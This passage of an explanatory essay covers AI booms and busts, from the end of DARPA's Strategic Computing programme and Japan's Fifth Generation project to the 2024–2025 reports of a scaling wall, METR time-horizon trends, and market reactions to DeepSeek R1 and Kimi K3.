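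Robert Simpson, who managed AI projects in Schwartz's office, countered with a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or at the prototype stage. He persuaded Craig Fields, who had become DARPA's director in 1989, to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991. Simpson's case had some merit. Strategic Computing's work on speech and on understanding written English met or exceeded its 1983 targets, and DART, software for planning military transport, was said to have repaid all the programme's spending on AI during the 1991 Gulf War. Schwartz was right about general-purpose expert systems, but his scepticism was less justified for the rest of the field.

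By the time Strategic Computing ended in 1993, DARPA had shifted the program's goal from machine intelligence to high-performance computing. Much of the money had moved from AI to other computer research, so the winter was harsher for AI than for computer science as a whole.

### The end of the Japanese project

According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, the Fifth Generation engineers built five models of parallel inference machine, one of them with 512 processors, and together these formed the world's fastest and largest system for processing knowledge. The main project ended in 1992, though some work continued for up to three years. Few customers wanted the machines because general-purpose computers were improving faster than any specialised design could. Customers had stopped buying Lisp machines for much the same reason.

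A *New York Times* article of June 1992, headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", named the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as one of the project's benefits, according to a summary by Watkins of San José State University. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) reply to such criticism that the project was meant as basic research for the benefit of the international community, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. They made this defence after the project had disappointed commercially, and it is hard to reconcile with a trade ministry paying for the work. If it is true, though, Congress spent heavily to counter a commercial challenge that Japan did not intend.

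By the time both programmes ended, the American lead in AI and software had grown. Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, since commercial companies such as Microsoft and the chip makers did much of the work, and Cooper and Kahn had judged Japan to be behind from the start.

### A model of boom and bust

Could anyone have seen the bust coming from the boom itself? Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, offer a mathematical model in which heavy investment can produce a crash without any bad news. For each technology they follow supply, demand and investment:

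change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand/u) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Investment builds supply, and supply wears out at a rate d. Demand grows at a rate r towards a ceiling u, the size of the market, and falls as customers get what they want. Sales equal α × supply × demand, and they attract more investment, which otherwise fades at a rate c. The important number is α, which sets how strongly sales use up demand and draw in new money. Supply lags behind investment, so when α is high, investors are still paying for new capacity after demand has started to fall.

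With the market's size, u, fixed at 100 and the chosen values for the other parameters, the system settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and swings between boom and bust indefinitely if α is higher. The upper threshold is inversely proportional to u, so a market that has grown fivefold becomes unstable at an α of about 0.001, even if investors behave exactly as before.

Roman and Bertolotti then link ten technologies in a network, each to about five others. Strong demand for one technology enlarges the markets for its neighbours, at a rate σ, and no market ever shrinks. When both α and σ are low, demand overshoots and then settles. When either is high, demand goes through irregular booms and busts, generally larger each time, until it collapses to zero. The pattern is mathematically chaotic, and two runs that began with demand differing by 0.01 soon moved far apart.

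The mechanism is plausible for the 1980s, when a few early successes drew heavy investment into expert systems. But the model leaves out much of what happened, including competition from cheaper products such as the workstation and whether the technology did what its makers promised. Demand for expert systems did not fall to zero either. Roman and Bertolotti acknowledge that the 1980s winter also had deeper intellectual causes.

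The model is even weaker as a forecasting tool. Its numbers were chosen to illustrate typical behaviour, not estimated from the AI industry. Its closest match with real data is a visual resemblance to sales of NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of online items, between 2017 and 2021. The paper's policy advice also fits poorly with its results. It recommends spreading innovation more widely through open standards and shared knowledge, which prolongs growth in a simpler version of the model without investment, but in the full model faster spread is one of the two causes of the crashes.

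They describe the model as "not predictive in a temporal sense", and chaos would make a bust hard to date even if the equations were exactly right. The model does support the conditional claim that a growing market in which investment follows sales can crash even while the technology keeps improving. Someone would have to measure α and σ for the AI industry to say whether it is in that position now.

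## The reports of a scaling wall in 2024 and 2025

Neural networks ended the second AI winter in the 2010s, and from about 2020 AI companies improved them mainly by making them bigger. In November 2024 journalists reported that this approach was giving disappointing results at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Doubts returned in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. The press covered both episodes widely, but they affected spending much less than ALPAC, Lighthill or Schwartz had.

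### What the scaling laws predict

In pre-training, a language model learns by guessing the next word of a text over and over. Its "loss" measures how badly it guesses. A loss of 2.5 means that the model is about as unsure as if it had to choose among 12 equally likely words, because e^2.5 is about 12. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss falls in a smooth and predictable way as developers add computing power, data and parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, gives the general form:

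L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used in training, L∞ is a floor below which the loss never falls, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss drops. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05 for computing power and used no floor. At that rate, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Suppose a model trained with $1 million of computing has a loss of 2.5:

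| Spending on computing | Loss | Equally likely words |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| $10 million | 2.23 | 9.3 |
| $100 million | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| $1 billion | 1.77 | 5.9 |

Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and brings a smaller gain. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the computing power. If the loss cannot fall below some level above zero, the returns are even smaller.

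Diminishing returns were therefore part of the scaling laws from the start, and a company could see them even if the laws held perfectly. A "wall" would mean either that the loss had stopped following the curve, or that it kept falling but the models stopped becoming more useful. The loss can stop following the curve if developers run short of text, because Kaplan and colleagues assumed a sufficiently large dataset. Usefulness is harder to predict, since the laws don't show how well a model with a loss of 1.99 can fix software.

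### The reports of November 2024

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". The claim carried more weight in November 2024 because it now came from inside AI companies. On 9 November *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff to expect a significantly better model.

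Two days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had plateaued. By then he had started a rival company with far less money than OpenAI or Google, so he stood to gain if investors stopped believing that the company with the biggest budget would win.

Bloomberg followed with a report on three companies, which TechCentral republished. OpenAI had finished Orion's first round of training in September. The model did badly on coding questions unlike those it had trained on, partly because there was too little code to train it with. Google's next version of Gemini fell short of the company's expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted. By October Anthropic had removed the words "coming soon" from its pages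 about the model, which a spokesman attributed to marketing policy.

These reports came from anonymous staff who compared models with private hopes, so outsiders could not tell whether the models had fallen below the scaling curve or only below those hopes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called "scaling laws" a misnomer. He described them as "empirical regularities" that he would bet on but was not certain of. He expected the cost of training a leading model to rise from $100 million to $100 billion within a few years. By the formula above, that thousandfold increase would cut the loss by about 29% if the price of computing stayed the same.

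The story about Orion proved accurate. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged developers 30 times as much per word of input as it did for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored 138 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score and is produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That was only two points above the best earlier model of its type. GPT-4o had scored 129, and GPT-5 later scored 150. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

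### The replies and the share prices

Altman answered on social media that "there is no wall". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, told a company conference on 19 November that the scaling laws were observations and not laws of physics, that some scepticism was healthy, and that a new kind of scaling was emerging in models that work for longer on each question. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors the next day that pre-training was still scaling, and that companies now had two further uses for computing power, in the training that follows pre-training and in answering questions. All three profited if customers kept buying computing power, though the new kinds of scaling that Nadella and Huang described were real.

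Investors hardly reacted. On Monday 11 November, the first trading day after *The Information*'s report, Nvidia's shares fell 1.6% while the American market rose slightly. Even that fall may have had another cause, because Reuters had reported over the weekend that the United States had ordered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, to stop some shipments to China. By early January 2025 Nvidia's shares were at a record. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, warned of a possible third AI winter but noted that the news had not yet affected Wall Street.

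Under the valuation formula, a slowdown claim should hurt a chip maker only if it lowers the number of chips investors expect the company to sell. The reports did not lower that number. Orion's troubles could lead a company to train fewer giant models, but they could equally lead it to spend the same money on other kinds of computing, and Huang was telling investors that this shift was already happening.

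### From larger models to reasoning models

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pre-trained one. Its developer then gives it many problems with answers a computer can check, mostly in maths and programming, and adjusts it to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. The finished model writes out a long chain of working before it answers a question. The developer can therefore improve results by using more computing power for this extra training, for each answer, or for both.

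Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier built poker programs, told a conference in October 2024 that letting one of them think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger. Poker is a narrow game, and language models gain less from extra thinking time. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a chart showing that each equal gain in accuracy on a hard maths test took several times more computing power. The new method had diminishing returns too, but the companies were still early on the curve, where gains took relatively little computing power.

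OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, the same month it finished Orion's first round of training and two months before the reports. It must have been working on o1 well before it knew how Orion had turned out, and journalists had written about an early version of the project in November 2023. Bloomberg's account also mentioned o1 and a similar effort at Google. The November reports therefore described a change already under way, and they may have sped up the public explanation of that change more than the change itself. In February 2025 Altman announced that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without o1's kind of reasoning.

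### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had compared using it to having an expert with a doctorate in every subject. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose between a fast and a slow version made the model seem weaker than it was. Some charts in the launch presentation were wrong, and users objected so strongly to losing GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back. Commentators declared that AI had stalled, and some opponents of AI regulation repeated the claim.

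The disappointment depended partly on what people compared GPT-5 with. It scored 24 points above the original GPT-4 on the Epoch index, but only three above o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April. OpenAI had spread the improvement over several models, so no single release felt like a leap. Two weeks after the launch, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress that year had been somewhat faster than its historical rate but not much faster, and that much larger training runs had brought no very large jumps. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible for 2025, so the result was disappointing by that standard even though progress had not slowed.

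On 14 August Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He also said that OpenAI expected to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

Then, on 18 August, *Fortune* publicised *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group linked to the MIT Media Lab. Its main finding was that 95% of organisations had earned nothing from their generative AI projects, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion. Challapally and colleagues had reviewed about 300 public projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers. The figure referred to tools built into a company's own work, and only 5% of these had got past the pilot stage with a measurable effect on profit. General chatbots had done better, with nearly 40% of organisations adopting them. The sample was small and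 the test was strict. The group was also developing software for connecting AI agents, which was close to the remedy the report recommended. The finding also concerned how well companies used AI, and companies can use it poorly even while the models improve quickly.

On 19 August Nvidia's shares fell 3.5%, those of the software company Palantir fell 9%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.5%. The index lost another 1% over the next two days. It regained most of the loss on 22 August, after the chair of the Federal Reserve hinted at lower interest rates, and by 8 September it was at a record high.

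Newspapers blamed Altman's remark and the MIT-linked report for the fall in share prices. The timing fits, but investors were also nervous about the central bank's speech, and a firm that bets on falling share prices had just attacked Palantir's valuation. GPT-5's reception is the least likely cause, since the Nasdaq set several records in the week after the launch. Investors seem to have been worried by the suggestion that customers were not making money from AI, which bears directly on sales forecasts.

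### Gemini 3 and the spending

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It took first place on the Epoch index with 153, against 146 for Google's best model in June. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, attributed the jump to better pre-training and better training afterwards, and wrote that there were no walls in sight. He was answering the reports of the previous November, one of which had concerned Google's own model. Vinyals had an interest in making this claim, and because Google did not publish how much computing it had used, nobody outside could check whether the model lay on the scaling curve. But a large gain from pre-training is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method was exhausted. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 3% the next day. Two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT in response to competition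 from a rival, which suggests that OpenAI did not think the whole field had stalled.

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, put roughly $250 billion into capital expenditure in 2024. In January and February 2025, soon after the first wave of reports, they announced plans totaling about $320 billion for the year. They spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). When they reported results in late October 2025, two months after the second wave, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised their forecasts and Microsoft reported its highest quarterly spending so far. In October 2026, *Fortune* reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025.

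Without the slowdown claims, the companies might have spent even more. This looks unlikely, because their spending plans rose soon after each wave of claims and they were reporting more demand for computing than they could meet. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. But that slowdown began before the first reports of a scaling wall.

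Competition explains much of the companies' indifference. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. A company that wrongly believed the slowdown claim would lose customers to a rival that had kept building. Jack Schwartz, who cut DARPA's AI budget in the late 1980s, faced no such rival and controlled the money himself, while the people who doubted scaling in 2024 controlled very little of the money spent on AI.

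### How the slowdown claims fared

The best measure of whether progress slowed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

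*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was about 3.6 months by November 2026, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Progress on this measure was accelerating during the period when commentators reported a wall.

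Estimates of the exact horizons are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for a model that METR had rated at about 12 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for a model as tasks that take them 30, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models went through that easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024. If anything, then, the measure overstates progress before the wall reports and understates the speed-up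 since.

The Epoch index shows why people believed in a wall. The best score rose only from 126 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to 129 in May 2024, so it was fairly accurate to say then that progress had nearly stopped over the previous year. But when Epoch AI looked for a change in the trend, it found that progress had sped up by 90% in April 2024, seven months before the Orion reports. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among others, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above that trend.

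These gains may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, all weighted towards programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new AI tests that models had designed and found none of them useful.

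Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, the horizon extrapolated from test scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam adds that the gap is widening. This is a serious objection to using the charts to forecast what AI can do in an office. It is weaker as evidence of a slowdown, because in the same OpenAI data, the share of research tasks taking a person two to four hours that its agents completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026.

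In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

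Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had a stake in finding that sceptics expected progress to be too slow, but he also reported his own errors. One was setting his early forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because he could not tell which would last. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on economic output and employment by now.

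## DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in history. Most commentators blamed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The claim was that engineers had found a much cheaper way to build strong models, which is closer to saying that AI is speeding up than that it is slowing down. Slowdown claims had hurt Nvidia far less. Its shares fell 1.6% on the first trading day after the November 2024 reports of a scaling wall.

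In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3, and share prices fell again. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the two episodes. The American market fell by about the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most.

### What the $5.576 million covered

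R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, an ordinary pre-trained model it had released in December 2024. Both are open-weight models. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's engineers added up the chip time that training V3 had taken. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and later training took 5,000. They assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

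2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The engineers added that this figure covered only the official training run, not their earlier research and test runs. It also left out salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Because it used a rental price, it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips.

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1's own training, $294,000, in September 2025, eight months after the fall in share prices. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this came on top of about $6 million for V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the chip-hours behind the $294,000. DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a trial version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, and used 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, again at $2 each.

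American models had cost much more to train. Taboga cites Stanford University's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4's computing and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Like DeepSeek's figure, these estimates cover only training, so the comparison is fair. But many people compared DeepSeek's figure with the billions of dollars that American companies were spending on everything. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), analysts of the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total.

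Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought V3's training cost was unremarkable even on a fair comparison. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models of a year before, which accounted for perhaps another factor of two. A cost eight times lower than theirs would therefore have been on trend, and he said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, but he took DeepSeek's own cost figure at face value.

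### What R1 told investors

Customers could check R1's price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable reasoning model, o1-preview, and $10 for GPT-4o, which did not reason at length. Anyone with enough chips could run R1 and sell access to it, so competition would hold the price close to the cost of the computing.

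If a model near the frontier needed so little computing, the forecasts of chip sales behind Nvidia's share price looked too high. The company's value could fall even if investors still expected sales to grow. In the valuation formula V = C/(r − g), where C is next year's cash flow, cutting expected growth (g) from 6% to about 5.2% lowers a company's value by 17% if the required return (r) is 10%. But the cut in growth has to be permanent, which is a lot to conclude from one model.

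Patel and colleagues pointed out that within a month, investors had gone from worrying that scaling no longer worked to worrying that methods were improving too fast. People took both as bad news for Nvidia.

### The week between the release and the fall

DeepSeek published V3's training cost in late December and released R1 on 20 January, but Nvidia's shares did not fall sharply until 27 January. By that day DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, a week after machine-learning researchers started discussing the model.

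Some of the delay was sensible, because a company's claims about its own product deserve little weight until outsiders have tried it. During that week, outsiders confirmed that R1 was good and cheap to run, but could not confirm that it had been cheap to train. The evidence for the $5.576 million figure was no stronger on 27 January than a month earlier, and the app's popularity was, if anything, a reason to expect more demand for chips.

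The difference was that far more people had heard the story. It fits Shiller's idea of a narrative that spreads like a disease, since "China did for $6 million what cost America billions" is easy to repeat. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation, and suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning. Patel and colleagues, who had been writing about DeepSeek for months, noted that Google had released a reasoning model in December that received none of the hype, though it was cheaper than R1 and scored higher on the few results Google published.

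An event study that used the release date as its event would have missed the fall. Taboga instead chose the window in which commentators said prices had moved, and admits that its boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. This choice is also a problem, because a window selected for its large fall will always show a large fall.

### What Kimi K3 told investors

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. It ranked third on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people had expected this to take longer. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months.

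K3 was not nearly as cheap as R1 had been. Its price per token also understated its cost, because it produced about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, against a median of 63 million for other models. The last column of the table accounts for this by showing the cost of running all the tests on each model.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running all the tests |
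|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $6.00 | $640 |

Taboga concludes that K3 was a near-frontier model "priced like one". That slightly overstates its price, since K3 cost less than half as much as Fable 5 to test. But o1-preview's output had cost 27 times as much as R1's, and no gap in 2026 was close to that size. K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison. Moonshot did not claim to have trained it cheaply, and running it well took Nvidia chip racks that cost $4 million to $6 million each, according to an analyst quoted by Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

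K3 therefore gave investors little reason to expect lower chip sales, but it showed them that customers had one more company to buy a frontier model from. The releases of R1 and K3 also revived the argument over whether American chip controls were working.

### Who lost money

Taboga measured price changes over one trading day in 2025, from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January, and over two trading days in 2026, from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

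| | R1, January 2025 | K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

In 2025 the losses fell on companies that sold computing power, while Meta, which buys a lot of it, gained. In 2026 the losses hit Zhipu and MiniMax hardest, two Chinese companies whose main business is selling AI models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until K3 came out, and both models were designed for long programming tasks.

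Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but their shares barely fell or even rose. Taboga argues that these companies can make money from AI through their other products, customers and data centres, whereas a company that sells little besides a model loses its advantage when somebody releases a better one. This is plausible, but Gordon mentions that Alibaba and Tencent had also invested in Moonshot, so they stood to gain from K3's success.

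These returns are not adjusted for the movement of the market, and Taboga does not present them as the effects of the two releases. If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the market, the 1.5% fall in the S&P 500 would account for three percentage points of Nvidia's fall each time, leaving 14 points in 2025 but fewer than two in 2026.

Other news could easily explain those two points. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were already selling chip shares and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell 7.29% on 17 July, but Asia Times reported that it had just forecast profit margins of 65% to 67%, below the 70% the market expected. Taboga warns that the effect of a release could also be larger than the raw falls, because good news elsewhere may have hidden part of it.

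Zhipu fell too far for the general decline to explain it, but Taboga's two-day window is poorly timed to measure the fall. Zhang (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu plunges, and Kimi was only the trigger"), reports that K3 came out in the early hours of 17 July in China and that Zhipu fell 28.49% that day. The two-day loss of 35.1% therefore implies that Zhipu had already lost about 9% on 16 July, before the release. It fell another 19.56% on Monday 20 July, after the window had closed, which brought its loss over the first two trading days after the release to about 42%.

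Zhipu was also fragile. Huxiu's *智谱股价单日暴跌28.5% 市值蒸发超2000亿港元* (2026) reports that the shares had peaked at HK$2,980 and closed at HK$1,107 on 17 July after falling 28.5% in a day, so they had lost nearly half their value before K3 appeared. Zhang adds that Zhipu had spent 93% of the money from its January stock market listing by the end of June, and had raised another HK$31 billion in July that it expected to use up by the end of 2027. Investors who had paid for Zhipu's lead learned from K3 that a lead might last only weeks. They could test the product themselves, and they reacted within hours.

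### Whether cheaper models reduced the demand for chips

On the day Nvidia's shares collapsed, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, both posted that people would use more AI as it became cheaper. Nadella cited the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons's observation that people often use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. Jeremy Kahn (2025) explained in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that this happens when demand is elastic, meaning it responds strongly to price.

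Suppose a better method cuts the computing needed for each answer by a factor of m, and the price falls in proportion. If a 1% fall in price raises use by about e per cent, use grows by a factor of m^e, and the total computing that customers need changes by a factor of

m^(e − 1)

If the method is ten times as efficient and e is 1.5, customers need about three times as much computing. If e is 0.5, they need about a third as much. On 27 January 2025 nobody knew e for AI, so the facts about R1 were compatible with either a boom or a slump in chip sales.

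Demand for AI did boom after R1 came out. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories grew almost fortyfold, even though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

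Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show what chip sales would have been without cheaper models. OpenRouter was itself growing, and reasoning models use many more tokens per task. Amodei had offered a different mechanism. He argued that if a new method halves the cost of reaching a given score, a company spends its original budget, or a larger one, on a smarter model, because smarter models are worth so much more. Chip sales would then rise even if customers were slow to respond to lower prices.

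Patel and colleagues thought the Jevons argument was exaggerated but closer to the truth than talk of a glut. Four days after the fall, they reported that prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips were already rising. Wall Street analysts also doubted the sell-off. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, quoted the investment bank Jefferies calling the reaction "largely overdone". Amodei, whose company buys rather than sells chips, found it "baffling". They were right about demand for at least the next 15 months.

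Some governments banned DeepSeek for security reasons that had little to do with the cost of computing. Australia barred its products from federal government systems on 4 February 2025, and the Czech Republic followed in July. An American bill to keep such models out of federal agencies had not passed by August 2026.

### Moonshot's shortage of capacity

Three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity and that it would reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity, according to *Chinese Startup Moonshot's Kimi K3 AI Model Halts New Subscription* (2026). Taboga takes this as evidence that customers buy a working service, and that a company that has published a frontier model may still lack the chips to provide that service.

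On Monday 20 July, while Zhipu was losing another fifth of its value in Hong Kong, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 5.4% in Shanghai. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) attributed the rise to expectations that competition among model developers would increase spending on infrastructure. In January 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek R1 had led investors to sell Nvidia. Moonshot's American rivals responded with new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was released within days and overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

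## Bond yields, share prices and news of faster AI progress

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3 became famous because share prices fell after their release, so studying them can't show how investors usually respond to news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, chose model release dates by rules unrelated to prices and measured what happened around all of them, mainly to US government bonds (Treasuries). In the July 2026 version, they report that long-term yields fell around the releases, mostly around models that led forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner, whereas economic theory predicts that yields would rise.

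### Thirty releases and the Treasury market

A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until it repays. When more investors want a bond, its price rises and its yield falls. A Treasury pays the same number of dollars whatever AI companies earn, so its price mainly reflects how much investors value money in the future. A share's price is harder to interpret because it can also change when investors expect different profits.

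Andrews and Farboodi listed the major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. The list has 30 dates between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and GPT-5.2's in December 2025. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%.

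The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders already had access to the models by then. METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Interest rates move for many reasons, so some of these falls could be coincidence. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. To check, the two economists drew random sets of dates 5,000 times, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and counted how often the change around those dates was as large as the change around the real ones. This happened about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, after a correction for having tested many kinds of bond, and 13% of the time in a window of 30 days either side.

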